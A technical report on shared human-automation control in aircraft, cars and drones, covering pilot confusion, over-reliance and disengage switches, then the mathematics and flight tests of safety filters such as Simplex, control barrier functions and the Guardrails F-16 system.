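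In January 1960 the automatic stability system of an early T-38 jet trainer began a small, fast oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched off the part that controlled pitch and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within about one cycle the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and later 8 g, close to its design limits. It recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it. A weight in the control linkage also contributed, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of switching off an assistant. But the National Research Council lists manual takeovers, mode changes and autopilot disconnections among the usual triggers of such oscillations.

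A pilot may not notice reduced control authority until they need all of it. Committee members saw this in a modified Learjet, whose pilot lined up 300 feet to the side of a runway and had to swerve across to it from a height of about 150 feet. The swerve was easy with normal controls. When the instructor made the control surfaces respond more slowly, the aircraft felt normal until the swerve, then began to oscillate close to the ground, and the instructor broke off the landing. Now aware of the fault, the pilot flew the next approach differently and avoided the oscillation.

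If the agent acts through the stick or steering wheel, a disagreement with the human becomes a physical struggle. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated the loads on a driver's arms and found that most were highest when the driver and the assistant had conflicting goals. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) showed in simulations that an assistant can reduce the struggle by yielding when the human stiffens. However, the struggle grew again as the minimum force that the assistant had to keep for a safe manoeuvre increased.

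### Surprise and confusion about who is flying

A sudden bang startles a pilot, and an instrument reading that makes no sense surprises them. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tested both reactions with 26 professional pilots in a motion simulator. Each pilot flew eight scenarios in a light twin-engined aircraft, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, shifting cargo and a false stall warning. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with their performance.

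No agent intervened in these flights, and the clicking task measured spare mental capacity rather than how well the pilots flew. Still, an abrupt override near the ground would probably startle most pilots, who would then have to work out what the agent was doing while thinking more slowly than usual.

Pilots can also be wrong about what the automation is doing. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed on the approach to San Francisco, but it was in a mode that didn't. The aircraft hit a sea wall and three passengers died. *Flight rules for clinical AI* uses the crash as an example of how dependence on automation persists in an industry with a mature safety system.

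Blended control can be even harder to follow because the agent doesn't clearly switch on or off. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) warn that people may be unable to tell their own inputs from the agent's corrections. A pilot who can't tell them apart may take credit for a good landing that the agent produced.

Experience with conventional controls doesn't necessarily help pilots adapt to new ones. The German Aerospace Center tried a new set of controls for vertical take-off aircraft in a motion simulator. According to *Taming the Tilt* (2026), non-experts adapted quickly, while conventionally trained pilots needed more time. These findings come from early, informal feedback without measurements.

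### Over-reliance and slow takeover

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they no longer follow a task closely enough to take it over. In a classic 1995 experiment, an expert system automated a navigation task and then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do, and how much control they had kept strongly affected their awareness. In 1999, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported on 30 people who experienced several automation failures in a simulated task. They benefited most when the automation carried out the actions for them, but this also made them worse at recovering when it failed.

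One argument for shared control is that the pilot keeps steering. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate how far this argument holds for cars. The human and the automation take turns in traded control, while in haptic shared control both push on the same steering wheel, so the driver feels which way the automation is pushing.

Abbink, who defends shared control, relies partly on a 2008 driving-simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Every driver using full automation went off the road, while those who shared the steering stayed on. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare and shouldn't decide the matter.

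Petermeijer, assessing the debate, finds little evidence that keeping people's hands on the controls makes them pay attention. People may also offset the safety that assistance adds by taking more risks. In another simulator study, drivers averaged 113.3 kilometres per hour with shared steering and 105.7 without it. The Monash volunteers flew more hastily with their landing agent, which suggests that this can happen with drones too.

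### Slower learning and lost skill

Srivastava and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of how blended assistance affects learning. Sixty people, mostly students, learned either to race a car or to park one in a driving simulator. Each task had three groups of ten. One group practised alone, and another practised with a blend that gave the agent 80% of the control. The third used the researchers' new method, which steers learners towards situations where they have the most to gain. It estimates this from the difference between two expected rewards:

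learning value of a situation = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The value is low when the learner can already cope alone or when help makes little difference. The method also reduces the agent's share of control where the value is high, so that learners experience more of the effects of their own actions.

Everyone took tests without assistance before and after practising. In racing, the group that practised with the new method improved its lap time about five times as much as the group that used plain blending. Practising without assistance improved lap time even more, but with more than twice as many collisions during practice. In parking, the new method's advantage over plain blending was greatest from an unfamiliar starting angle, where the gain was more than seven times as large. Plain blending was still the safest way to practise parking.

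The experiment took each person about an hour and had only ten people in each group, so the exact ratios are uncertain. It also measured how fast beginners learned, but Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a remedy for skill atrophy, the loss of skills people already have.

The type of help matters. In one part of *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, 30 novices either practised racing alone for five minutes or had an agent take 80% of every control except one, such as the throttle, which they controlled fully. Average lap times fell by 29 seconds with this help and by 11 seconds without it. A pilot trainer could similarly leave one axis of the drone to the student, though nobody appears to have tested this in flight.

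Evidence that experienced pilots lose skills is weaker. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 laboratory experiment in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing at a target. After a break of one or two years they did worse, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. This suggests that a short practice session could restore lost skill, but a pilot whose agent fails during a landing has no time for one. Comparisons of airline pilots also suggest that those who land less often fly less well by hand, but the groups flew different aircraft.

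### Distrust and switching off useful help

Pilots can have good reason to distrust an agent that is usually right. If one flight in 1,000 needs a rescue, and the agent performs every rescue but also intervenes unnecessarily in one of every 100 other flights, about 91% of its interventions will be unnecessary. A pilot who switches the agent off avoids all of these but also loses the chance of being rescued, which they may never have needed so far.

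Car drivers give similar reasons for not using assistance. In surveys that de Winter and colleagues cite, some said the system annoyed or distracted them, and drivers trusted lane-keeping systems that push on the wheel less than systems that control speed or only warn. In a test-track study, automation steered a car close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control could correct its path and keep it on but felt it pushing back. Drivers preferred shared control, which suggests that people tolerate some resistance if they can overcome it.

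No comparable experiment seems to have measured how often pilots switch off a learned assistant, or how many accidents this causes.

### Remedies

A stick with force feedback pushes back when the agent's command differs from the pilot's, so the pilot feels the difference immediately. In one driving simulator, force feedback reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 23 centimetres to about 15. Most drone controllers have only springs in their sticks, so they would need motors to provide this feedback.

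**Displays of intention.** Backman and colleagues found that the red and green lights on the 2023 Monash drone significantly reduced pilots' mental demand and effort, and cut the time for photographing a platform by about 20%. But when the drone started near the platform and already faced the right way, the agent had little evidence of the pilot's intention and was slow to show green. Some pilots hovered and waited for the light when they would otherwise have tried to land. The team also tried an augmented-reality headset that projected the drone's position and orientation. Of those who commented on what they disliked, 36% said the headset made it harder to see. Some pilots watched only the line projected on the floor, which could lead them to fly into a branch outdoors.

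*Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the abrupt switch between automation and manual driving with a period of shared steering. A similarly gradual handover would give the pilot in the table above time to reduce the exaggerated stick movements before the gain reached 1.2. It is a poor choice when the agent is pushing towards an obstacle.

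The assistant should have a disengage control that the pilot can reach without letting go of the stick. Disengaging should leave the vehicle in a state the pilot can handle. The 737 MAX's cutout switches failed to do this on the Ethiopian flight. On a drone, disengaging could first command a brief hover, if there is room, so the pilot starts again from a standstill.

Pilots who have practised with an agent that sometimes fails may stay more alert, though they may also trust it less when it is right. The Learjet pilot avoided the second oscillation after experiencing the first. In a driving experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, people braked later in an emergency after using perfectly reliable automation than after using automation that worked only half the time.

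### Should the pilot have the final say?

The best reason to let pilots disengage an agent is that they may have information it lacks, like the pilot who climbs to avoid a child on the landing pad. If the agent is wrong and the pilot can't stop it, having a human at the controls provides no protection. Another reason is that pilots may be held responsible for what the agent does, which would be unfair if they had no means of stopping it. Abbink cites a 2022 study in which people blamed the driver more than the manufacturer or the lawmaker for a crash after a sudden automation failure.

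De Winter's case for giving automation the final say uses a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. In one condition the automation disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere. In others the driver and automation shared the wheel, and some drivers hit the pedestrian even though the automation was steering correctly. The researchers also tested automation that deliberately steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter used the results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right 99% of the time:

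| Who controls the steering | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, weak guidance | 228 |

By this calculation, automation alone would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time. But the calculation includes only real emergencies and leaves out false alarms in ordinary driving, where the human is doing nothing wrong and the automation creates the danger.

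Whether pilots should be able to switch off an agent depends on whether more crashes would happen because they switch it off when it is right or because they can't switch it off when it is wrong. For example, if switching off a correct agent caused 5 crashes in a million flights, and being unable to switch off a mistaken one would cause 20, pilots should have the switch. The balance could go the other way if the agent's false interventions are nearly harmless, as a brief climb in clear air usually is. No one has published these two numbers for a learned assistant in flight.

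Pilots can keep the final say over a system that also acts when they are unconscious. The F-16's ground collision system acts without permission when a pilot blacks out, and it still has a switch that lets conscious pilots disengage it. People often give unconscious pilots as their first example against the pilot's final say, but a disengage button doesn't stop the system from acting in that case, because an unconscious pilot can't press it.

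A disoriented pilot is wrong about what the drone is doing, may be confident anyway, and might switch off an agent that is flying it away from a wall. Disorientation is common with drones. In the 2023 Monash study, 53% of the volunteers who said what they found hardest mentioned keeping track of the drone's orientation or working out which way to push the stick. The study didn't test whether disoriented pilots would switch off such an agent.

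People on the ground have the strongest claim to protection that a pilot can't switch off. A drone pilot who disengages an agent beside a crowd puts other people at risk of injury, usually from a safe distance. One compromise is to let the pilot disengage the learned agent, which has to estimate the pilot's goal, but not a separate limit that sets a fixed minimum distance from people. That limit would have to work regardless of the pilot's goal, and it could still do harm. If a statue is misidentified as a person in the drone's camera image while the battery is failing, the limit could keep the pilot from reaching the only clear place to land.

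## How a safety filter enforces hard limits in flight

A hard limit, such as a minimum distance from people, must hold whether the learned agent is right about the pilot's goal, wrong about it or switched off. Engineers therefore usually enforce it in a separate, much simpler component called a safety filter, which checks every command just before the vehicle carries it out. This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a system monitors, during operation, a component that has not been proved safe and limits or replaces its output when necessary.

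### Why the limit sits outside the agent

Even a large reward penalty for flying near people would be only a soft constraint, and nobody can tell from the trained network's weights whether the agent will obey the limit for every input.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a filter's proof covers any command, whether it comes from a pilot, a network or a mixture of the two. Retraining the agent therefore doesn't invalidate the proof. The proof is also easier than one about the agent would be, because it doesn't have to cover whether the flight is comfortable or heading for the right platform.

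Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter also adds parts that can fail, gives hackers another target and increases the evidence a regulator will want. They advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job. They also argue that a filter doesn't excuse a poor agent, since an agent that keeps flying at the limit will keep triggering interventions.

A filter also enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. In simulated drives in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026), a filter that checked for collisions detected none of the faults that made a car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Similarly, a drone filter that enforces only a minimum distance from people would not stop the drone from landing on the wrong pad.

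### The states that are still safe

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a person at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 100/10 = 10 metres. At 12 metres from the person, it has 2 metres to spare. At 9 metres, it can no longer stop in time, although it hasn't hit the person yet. For now, the example treats braking as the only way to avoid a collision.

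A filter therefore needs two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the limit holds at this moment, which here means any distance d of at least zero. The safe set S is smaller and contains only the states from which the limit can go on holding:

S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, with h(x) = d − v²/(2a)

The state x consists of the drone's distance d from the person and its speed v towards them. The margin h is 2 metres at a distance of 12 metres, zero at 10 metres and −1 metre at 9 metres. If the drone is hovering or moving away, h equals d. A real limit would also subtract a clearance of, say, 5 metres, omitted here for simplicity.

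The property that the filter has to guarantee is forward invariance:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

This means that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Whether that holds depends on who is in control. The set above is forward invariant under full braking, but not under a pilot who holds the stick forward. The maximal safe set is the largest set that some permitted command can always keep the vehicle inside. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses this set as the target for its filter for human racing drivers. A filter that uses a smaller set is still safe, but it interrupts people when they could have recovered by themselves.

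### Simplex

The oldest of the common designs is called Simplex. It has an unproved main controller, a trusted backup controller, a monitor and a switch. In an assisted drone, the main controller is the pilot and the learned agent together, and the backup could be full braking followed by a hover. Ten times a second, say, the system goes through these steps:

1. The monitor takes the measured state and the requested command and predicts the state at the next check.
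2. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
3. If it isn't, the switch discards the command and connects the backup.

If a pilot keeps flying toward a person at 10 metres per second, the filter allows the command at 12 metres from the person, where the predicted margin is 1 metre, and at 11 metres, where it is zero. At 10 metres the predicted margin is −1 metre, so the backup brakes at full strength and the drone stops just as it reaches the person. Real systems add a buffer so that the drone stops sooner.

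The proof that the aircraft stays in the safe set has two cases. If the command passes the check, the next state is in the safe set. Otherwise, the backup flies from a state in the safe set and never leaves that set. The proof therefore holds whatever the pilot or the network commands.

One disadvantage is that the drone goes from no braking to full braking in a tenth of a second. It may then chatter, with control switching back and forth between the pilot and the backup. If a headwind slows the drone slightly more than predicted, h rises and control returns to a pilot who is still pushing forward, so the backup has to brake again a moment later. Designers can prevent chatter by latching the switch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the drone stopping. The F-16's ground collision system, Auto GCAS, is a Simplex design that holds its pull-up until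 the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

A correct manoeuvre can also come at the wrong time, so the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid a pull-up during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting component has failed. A drone filter that enforces a minimum height needs a similar exception so that the drone can land.

The backup can be complex. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which the monitor simulates each backup path a planner proposes and stores the latest one that passes. If the planner fails, the vehicle can still fly the stored path. Even a neural network could propose the paths, as long as the monitor is trustworthy.

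### Control barrier functions

A gentler filter would start braking earlier and more softly. The mathematics goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where h = 0. This condition is hard to use directly because a computer that checks ten times a second can miss the boundary if the drone crosses it between checks. A rule that h may never decrease would be too strict. In the example, h decreases whenever the drone approaches the person with less than full braking, so the drone would have to brake as hard as it could even from 100 metres away.

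Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the condition that most researchers now use:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = κh. If κ is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres by up to 2 metres per second, and a margin of zero not at all. If some permitted command always meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

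For the braking drone, let u be the acceleration towards the person, so that braking is negative. Then

dh/dt = −v·(1 + u/5)

At 10 metres per second, this is −10 − 2u. With a margin of 2 metres, the condition is −10 − 2u ≥ −2, so u can be at most −4, which means the drone has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder.

The filter then looks for the permitted command nearest to the one it received:

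minimise (u − u_requested)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and −5 ≤ u ≤ 5

If the pilot asks to hold speed, the filter makes the drone brake at 4. If the pilot is already braking at 4.5, the filter changes nothing. With several controls, such as roll and pitch, the filter's calculation becomes a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly enough to repeat for every command.

κ determines how the filter feels to the pilot. At κ = 1, the filter begins to brake a drone flying at 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the person, where the margin is 10 metres. At κ = 5, it begins 12 metres from the person and has to build up its braking much faster.

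The barrier function h must include the speed. If h were the distance alone, dh/dt would be −v, which acceleration cannot change instantly. The command would then not appear in the condition, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. Extended barrier functions exist for such cases, but they must still account for the motors' limits.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Straight-line braking needs only a short formula from school physics, but there is usually no formula for an aircraft that banks, climbs and turns near several boundaries.

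### Backup sets and the blend

The backup-set method avoids the formula by simulation. The designer needs only a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states that are known to be safe indefinitely, called the backup set. For a multicopter this could be hovering clear of obstacles, and for a fixed-wing aircraft it could be circling in clear air. At every step the filter simulates the backup from the current state for T seconds and computes

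h(x) = min{smallest margin along the simulated path, margin of the end point inside the backup set}

In the simulation, the drone brakes for two seconds and ends in a hover, and its distance falls from 12 metres to 2. The smallest distance is 2 metres, so h = 2, as before. The simulation could also include details that would make the formula wrong, such as the time the drone takes to lean back before it can brake.

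Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre for their modified F-16. The turn's radius is V²/(g·tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must start the manoeuvre somewhat further away than that, because rolling into the turn takes time.

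Their filter, called Guardrails, doesn't switch to the backup or solve an optimisation. It blends:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max{0, h})

With β = 0.5 per metre, the shares for the drone are:

| Margin h (metres) | Backup's share | Pilot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 14% | 86% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the pilot asks to hold speed when the margin h is 2 metres, the filter applies 37% of full braking, or 1.8 metres per second squared. The margin then shrinks at about 6.3 metres per second, rather than the 10 metres per second it would without the filter. As h approaches zero, the pilot's share falls roughly in proportion to h, so the margin shrinks more and more slowly. At 10 metres per second, dh/dt never drops below −5h for this pilot, so the blend meets the barrier condition with κ = 5.

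This is still an average of two commands, like the one that sent the drone into the tree, but here the weights depend on the danger. If the average steers the drone towards the trunk, the margin shrinks and the backup takes full control while it can still turn away. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blend keeps the vehicle in the safe set if the backup alone would. The blend may still pull the aircraft to the right when the pilot was correctly passing on the left.

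The blend can also weaken commands that are plainly safe. If the drone hovers 2 metres from the person and the pilot asks to back away at 3 metres per second squared, blending with a backup that holds position reduces this to 1.9. The nearest-command filter would pass the request unchanged. The blend's advantage is that it needs only the value of h, while the nearest-command filter also needs the rate at which h changes with each state variable. When h comes from a simulated path, the computation needed to find those rates grows quickly with the number of variables.

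The filters respond quite differently to the same pilot. The middle column shows the case where the drone is 12 metres from the person and still flying at 10 metres per second, and the pilot asks to hold that speed.

| Filter | Braking at 12 metres | How braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, ten checks a second | None | At 10 metres, at full strength |
| Barrier, κ = 5 | None | Just inside 12 metres, building up quickly |
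| Barrier, κ = 1 | 4 m/s² | At 20 metres, building up slowly |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 1.8 m/s² | No fixed point; 5% of full braking at 16 metres |

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A filter with a fixed backup manoeuvre underestimates what the vehicle can do. At 8 metres from the person, the drone can no longer stop, so a filter whose only backup is braking treats a collision as unavoidable. But if the drone uses all of its 5 metres per second squared of acceleration to swerve, it moves 1.6 metres sideways in the 0.8 seconds it takes to cover that distance, which may be enough to miss the person.

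Hamilton-Jacobi reachability looks for the best possible manoeuvre from every state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes its two products: a monitor that measures whether failure is already unavoidable, and a policy that does the most to prevent it. The calculation treats flight as a game between the controls and a disturbance, such as wind, that always does its worst. Each state gets a value:

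V(x) = the smallest margin along the path, when the controls make it as large as they can and the disturbance makes it as small as it can

States where V is zero or below are the ones from which the disturbance can force a failure. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) call this set the backward reachable tube because the calculation works backwards in time from failure.

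The standard method lays a grid over all the states, which for the drone is a table of distances and speeds. Each cell's value starts as its distance from the person. The program then steps backwards in time, finds where the best command and the worst disturbance lead from each cell, and lowers the cell's value if the path gets closer to the person. With no wind and only braking available, the cell for 12 metres and 10 metres per second starts at 12, falls to 4.5 after one second of look-ahead, and settles at 2 after two seconds, the same h as before.

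Every extra variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, three need a million and six need a trillion. For this reason, the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls direct use of the method intractable in most cases. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and says that even small problems take seconds to minutes.

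Weekly and Bayen have since made small problems much faster to solve. On one workstation graphics processor, their program solved a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 values per variable in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat for every command. With 51 values per variable, it took 0.22 seconds, about 14 times as long. They say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The quadcopter model that Singletary and colleagues used has 13 variables, so even 31 values per variable would require a grid of more than 10¹⁹ cells.

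Fast computation matters because conditions can change during a flight. Engineers have usually computed the safe set once, before takeoff, and had the filter look up the stored results in the air. If the wind or the drone's load differs from what the calculation assumed, the safety guarantee no longer applies. Recomputing the safe set in flight fixes this only if the drone can measure the change.

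For larger problems, engineers use a simpler vehicle model, settle for one backup manoeuvre or train a network to approximate V, in which case the approximation needs its own proof. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that controllers derived directly from V are overcautious far from danger because they never let the safety value fall. Engineers usually address this by activating these controllers only near the boundary, which brings back some of the abruptness of Simplex.

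### What the guarantee depends on

These proofs all describe a mathematical model of the drone, so the guarantee applies to the real drone only as far as it behaves like the model. Each row below changes one thing in the example, while the filter still calculates a margin of 2 metres.

| What is different in reality | Distance needed (metres) | True margin at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 2.0 |
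| Braking starts 0.2 seconds late | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| The drone is flying at 11 m/s | 12.1 | −0.1 |
| A heavy load cuts braking to 4 m/s² | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| A gust cancels 0.5 m/s² of braking | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| The person runs towards the drone at 3 m/s | 16.9 | −4.9 |
| The person is really 9.5 metres away | 10.0 | −0.5 |

Filters nearly always use a simplified model of the vehicle. Guardrails treats the F-16 as a single point, ignores wind, and models the control systems as simple lags. Singletary and colleagues defend simplified models by citing robots on which filters built from even cruder models worked. That is reasonable evidence for similar conditions, but it doesn't prove that such a filter would work on a drone with a damaged propeller or a swinging load.

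A 10% sensor error in speed uses up the whole margin because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Failing to detect a person is worse because the filter then has no distance from which to compute h. False readings can also trigger a harmful intervention, as they did on the 737 MAX. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks that its data are arriving and plausible, and it doesn't act on a failed source.

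**Delay.** Camera processing, the radio link and the time the drone takes to tilt all add delay. A constant, known delay is the easiest of these problems to solve, because the filter can predict where the drone will be 0.2 seconds from now and check the command from there. At this speed, the drone travels 2 metres in that time. During an occasional delay of half a second, it would travel 5 metres and the correction would fail.

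**Actuator limits.** The barrier proof assumes that some available command always meets the condition. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier filter drives the vehicle back into the safe set after noise or model errors push it out, but this works only if the vehicle has control authority in reserve. Suppose an error has pushed the margin h to −0.5 metres. At κ = 1, the condition requires h to grow by 0.5 metres per second, which would take braking of 5.25 m/s², and the drone can brake at only 5 m/s². Full braking stops h from falling further, but the margin stays at −0.5 metres. The limits can also change during flight, because a multicopter uses the same motors to brake and to stay up.

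To avoid a person running towards it at 3 metres per second, a drone must brake and then back away at that speed. If the drone is flying at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap initially closes at 13 metres per second, so the drone needs 13²/(2 × 5) = 16.9 metres. It also needs empty space behind or above it for as long as the person keeps coming, so hovering is no longer safe indefinitely. Hamilton-Jacobi methods can handle this case properly by treating the person as an opponent, but only up to the top speed the designer assumed the person could reach.

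**Conflicting limits.** A filter can combine several limits by taking the smallest of their margins, but there may still be no command that satisfies them all. If the person runs at the drone, a wall is behind it and a height limit stops it from climbing, every command breaks a limit. Some systems deal with the most urgent limit first. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system might avoid the ground but then cross a boundary it was supposed to stay within. Planning for all the limits together produces better manoeuvres but costs much more to develop.

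The backup-set method handles conflicts between limits better, because the simulated manoeuvre must satisfy every limit at once. If it does, the limits are compatible, at least in the model. If no backup passes, the vehicle is already outside the computed safe set and the theorem gives no guarantee. Uzun and Yildiz avoid this problem in their simulated F-16 because switching off the assistance always meets their limits. A drone flying at a person has no such option, because doing nothing leads to a collision.

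### Robust filters and their price

A robust filter has to work for every disturbance within stated bounds. Suppose gusts can add or remove up to 0.5 metres per second squared. The barrier condition must then hold for the worst gust as well:

−10 − 2·(u + 0.5) ≥ −2

The required braking at 12 metres rises from 4 to 4.5 metres per second squared. This change isn't sufficient, because at the same speed and a margin of zero the condition would require 5.5, which is more than the drone can deliver. The designer also has to shrink the safe set by computing h with the 4.5 metres per second squared of braking that remain in the worst gust. This reduces the margin at 12 metres from 2 metres to 0.9. When there is no gust, full braking at a speed of 10 metres per second increases the new margin by about 1.1 metres per second, so the drone can recover from a small error.

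Hobbs and colleagues show that when several disturbances act at once and their bounds form a box, the filter needs to check only the corners of the box, not every combination. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the equations of motion themselves are slightly wrong. A robust backup-set filter replaces the single simulated path with a tube containing every path the disturbances could produce, and the whole tube has to stay clear of the person. The tube tends to widen as the simulation runs further ahead, so the longest manoeuvres lose the most room.

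If the filter has to cover the delay, speed error, heavy load and gust from the table together, it must assume the drone needs 19.5 metres to stop instead of 10. Adding the running person raises this to about 31 metres. At 12 metres from someone, the original filter would let the drone fly towards them at almost 11 metres per second, but the robust one would allow only about 5, a difference that a pilot trying to film a cyclist would notice at once.

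Even so, the bounds are only assumptions. If the designer allows for gusts of up to 0.5 and one of 2 arrives, the guarantee fails, as it would have without the robust version. Learned safe sets have the same weakness. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that their filter always keeps the vehicle inside its safe set. The proof assumes that their model of the vehicle under its backup controller is exactly right.

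Wide margins can also annoy pilots into switching the filter off. Auto GCAS has a separate mode with smaller buffers for low flying. An F-16 pilot who chooses it mostly risks their own life, whereas the same setting on a drone would endanger the people it flies past.

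## Tests of safety filters with pilots and injected faults

A filter's proof covers a model of the aircraft, so it can't show how the real aircraft will respond when a pilot pushes hard against a limit. In September 2024, pilots spent five flights in a modified F-16 trying to break the limits set by Guardrails, Singletary and colleagues' blended filter. Other researchers have tested filters with learned controllers, faulty data and faulty assistants, mostly in simulation.

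### The X-62A as a test aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. Almost a thousand students and staff of the Air Force Test Pilot School have used it to practise flying aircraft with dangerously poor handling, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The pilot flies the simulated aircraft with a second control stick, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* explains. The Air Force gave the aircraft its current name in 2021, during an upgrade that let autonomous software fly it.

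Engineers can try risky software on the VISTA aircraft because its safety doesn't depend on that software. USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, an older set of slides, describes the experimental computer as not critical to flight safety and says engineers can reprogram it in under an hour. Automatic monitors called safety trips disconnect the computer and return control to a safety pilot. The Air Current reports that when AI first controlled the aircraft, in late 2022, it did so only under tightly constrained conditions. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots can also disengage the AI themselves.

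Guardrails therefore had a second layer of protection behind it. Its altitude floor was also a software limit with thousands of metres of air below it, so a failure would have spoiled the test without endangering the crew.

### The Guardrails flights

The five flights took place between 9 and 20 September and included 14 test points, the individual planned trials of a flight-test programme. The filter adjusted two commands, the roll rate and the load factor (the number of g the pilot feels). The researchers had tuned its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

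| Limits | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Command stayed within the limits, but the measured value slightly exceeded them |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Flew at the ceiling, then at the floor | Stayed inside, with mild oscillation |
| Geofence (a virtual boundary in the airspace) | Rolled hard towards it | Flew along the boundary |
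| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | Banked about 60 degrees and stayed above the floor |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Stayed inside the geofence and altitude limits, with slight load-factor overshoots |

In the altitude test, the researchers wanted the pilot to always keep some control and to be free to fly away from a limit. The backup's share of the command never reached 100%, and it fell quickly when the pilot pitched away from the ceiling or the floor.

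The pilot had much less control in the geofence test. The filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side. Little of those commands got through because the backup's share was close to 100%. The aircraft could still follow the boundary, whereas a Simplex filter that held its backup to the end would have turned it round.

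In the combined tests, the limits came close to conflicting. In one test, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees beside the geofence. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 3.86 g at 75 degrees. At 76 degrees it is 4.13 g, so the aircraft would have had to exceed the 4 g limit to hold its altitude. Later in the same test, the pilot turned hard at the geofence with the nose down, reached the altitude floor and pulled up sharply. The filter allowed the pull-up but cut the command to 4 g.

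### Overshoot, oscillation and early action

Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft passed all 14 test points, although the measured load factor went beyond its limits by fractions of a g. The filter enforced this limit by clamping the command between 0.2 and 4 g. In its simplified model, the load factor approaches the command gradually and never passes it. For a pull from 1 g to 4 g, with a time constant τ, the model predicts

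load factor = 4 − 3·exp(−t/τ)

The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. If it behaved like a spring with a damping ratio of 0.7, a typical value for a well-damped system, it would overshoot by about 5% of the change, or 0.14 g. Clamping the command at about 3.85 g would keep the measured value below 4 g. The researchers suggest adding such a margin or using a more accurate model. The load-factor test therefore tested a plain limiter, much like an airliner's envelope protection, and provides little evidence about the barrier method.

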